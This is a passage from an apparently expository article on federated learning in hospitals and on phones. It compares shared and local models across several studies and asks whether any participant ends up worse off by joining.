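| HiRID (Bern) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Amsterdam | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

In the last column, a single model trained on pooled data from all five databases almost matched the local models. Most of the loss therefore came from the federated method, which combined decision trees grown separately at each site. But even the pooled model gave none of the five a clear advantage over working alone. These clients are unusually large, and eICU alone combines data from 208 hospitals.

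Smaller studies fit the same range. In *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation*, federated averaging reduced the error in measuring one spinal angle at all four hospitals with published figures, from 16.5 to 6.9 degrees at one with few images and from 5.9 to 5.1 degrees at one with many. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* compared shared and local models at two surgical centres. In predicting long stays in intensive care, the shared model matched one centre's own model (AUC 0.90) and fell slightly short of the other's (0.87 against 0.89).

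*Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* describes a federation run across three real sites. Extra rounds of training improved the model at some sites and made it worse at others, so choosing when to stop meant favoring some participants over others. The researchers settled on 50 rounds as a balance.

The table gives the results for studies that count losers.

| Study | Participants | How the shared model was built | No better off than alone |
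|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 80,000 Reddit users | Federated averaging | 9% |
| Wichmann and colleagues | 21 hospitals | Federated averaging, linear model | 12 |
| Wichmann and colleagues | 21 hospitals | Combined trees | 5 |
| Cao and colleagues | 23 hospitals | Combined predictions | 1, 5 and 4, by outcome |
| Sheikhalishahi and colleagues | 5 databases | Combined trees | 5 |
| Spinal angle study | 4 hospitals | Federated averaging | 0 |

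Participants lose by joining often enough that a hospital can't assume it will gain. Only one federation in this small sample served none of its participants, and it did not use federated averaging. None of these studies has clients that disagree about the right answer as sharply as the two groups that label digits differently.

Whether a participant gains or loses also depends on who else joins. *Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy* (2026) includes Cleveland and the Hungarian hospital, two of the four hospitals in the heart disease data, alongside the much larger Framingham data set. Cleveland gained 3.2 points of F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, and the Hungarian hospital gained 2.8, while Framingham's score stayed about the same.

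### Have participants left?

There is very little public evidence that a real participant has left or refused a federation because the model served it badly. None of the studies above reports such a case. The departures in the MaxFL and FedUCA experiments followed a rule the researchers programmed.

The closest evidence comes from Cao and colleagues, who describe a recent shift among American health systems towards training models on their own data. They attribute it to privacy concerns and to models that work poorly when moved between hospitals, and note that electronic record systems now make local retraining easier. But these health systems weren't leaving federations, and poor performance was only one of their reasons. Cao and colleagues also say that few clinics have adopted federated learning at all, partly because it is complicated.

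The lack of recorded departures doesn't show that participants are satisfied. In many of these studies, the researchers already held all the data and simulated the federation, so no hospital could leave. Sheikhalishahi and colleagues, for example, ran all five clients on one machine. In a real federation, hospitals that declined to join would not appear in the results.

### What a federation would need to measure

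The participants in a federation could determine whether joining leaves any of them worse off by comparing each client's loss under the shared model with its loss under its own model, on the same held-out records. *FedMann*, a study of the blood cancer multiple myeloma, uses nearly this design, testing a site's local model, the federated model and the other site's model on the same held-out patients.

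The local baseline needs as much care as the shared model. Each client should tune its own model, stop training when performance on separate validation data is best, and start from the same pretrained weights if the federation uses them. FLamby reused settings chosen on the pooled data, which may not suit a small hospital. Yu and colleagues and Cao and colleagues tested on the most recent records, which is closer to the decision a hospital faces, because it will use the model on future patients.

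Whether participants lose by joining also depends on the measure. For predicting deaths in hospital, federated averaging had a higher average AUC than the hospitals' own models but a very slightly lower accuracy. Participants should agree on the measure before they see the results.

Small clients will struggle to tell whether joining helped them. Suppose the shared model is truly 2 points more accurate than a hospital's own model, and exactly one of the two is right on 10 per cent of records. The hospital would need about 2,000 held-out records to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. Counts of losers can mislead if they don't allow for this noise. If every hospital truly gained 1 point and each measurement had a standard error of 2 points, about 31 per cent would appear to lose.

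Phones can make the comparison without revealing their data. Wang, Mathews and colleagues tested fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of phones running Google's keyboard (*Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, 2019).

1. The server sends the global model to a phone, which splits its stored text into older and newer parts.
2. The phone measures the global model's accuracy on the newer part.
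3. It fine-tunes the model on the older part and measures again.
4. It reports the two results, and the server builds a histogram of the changes.

With the best settings, mean accuracy rose from 16.6 to 19.0 per cent, and 47 per cent of users gained at least 2 points. Accuracy fell for some users, so the researchers proposed that a phone accept the fine-tuned model only if it passes a test.

The experiment compared two versions of the federated model, so it can't show which participants would have done better alone. The share of clients that Motley reports as "hurt" by personalisation has the same limitation, because it compares their personal models with the global one. Also training a local model from scratch in step 3 would give the missing comparison, but each phone would have to do more computing.
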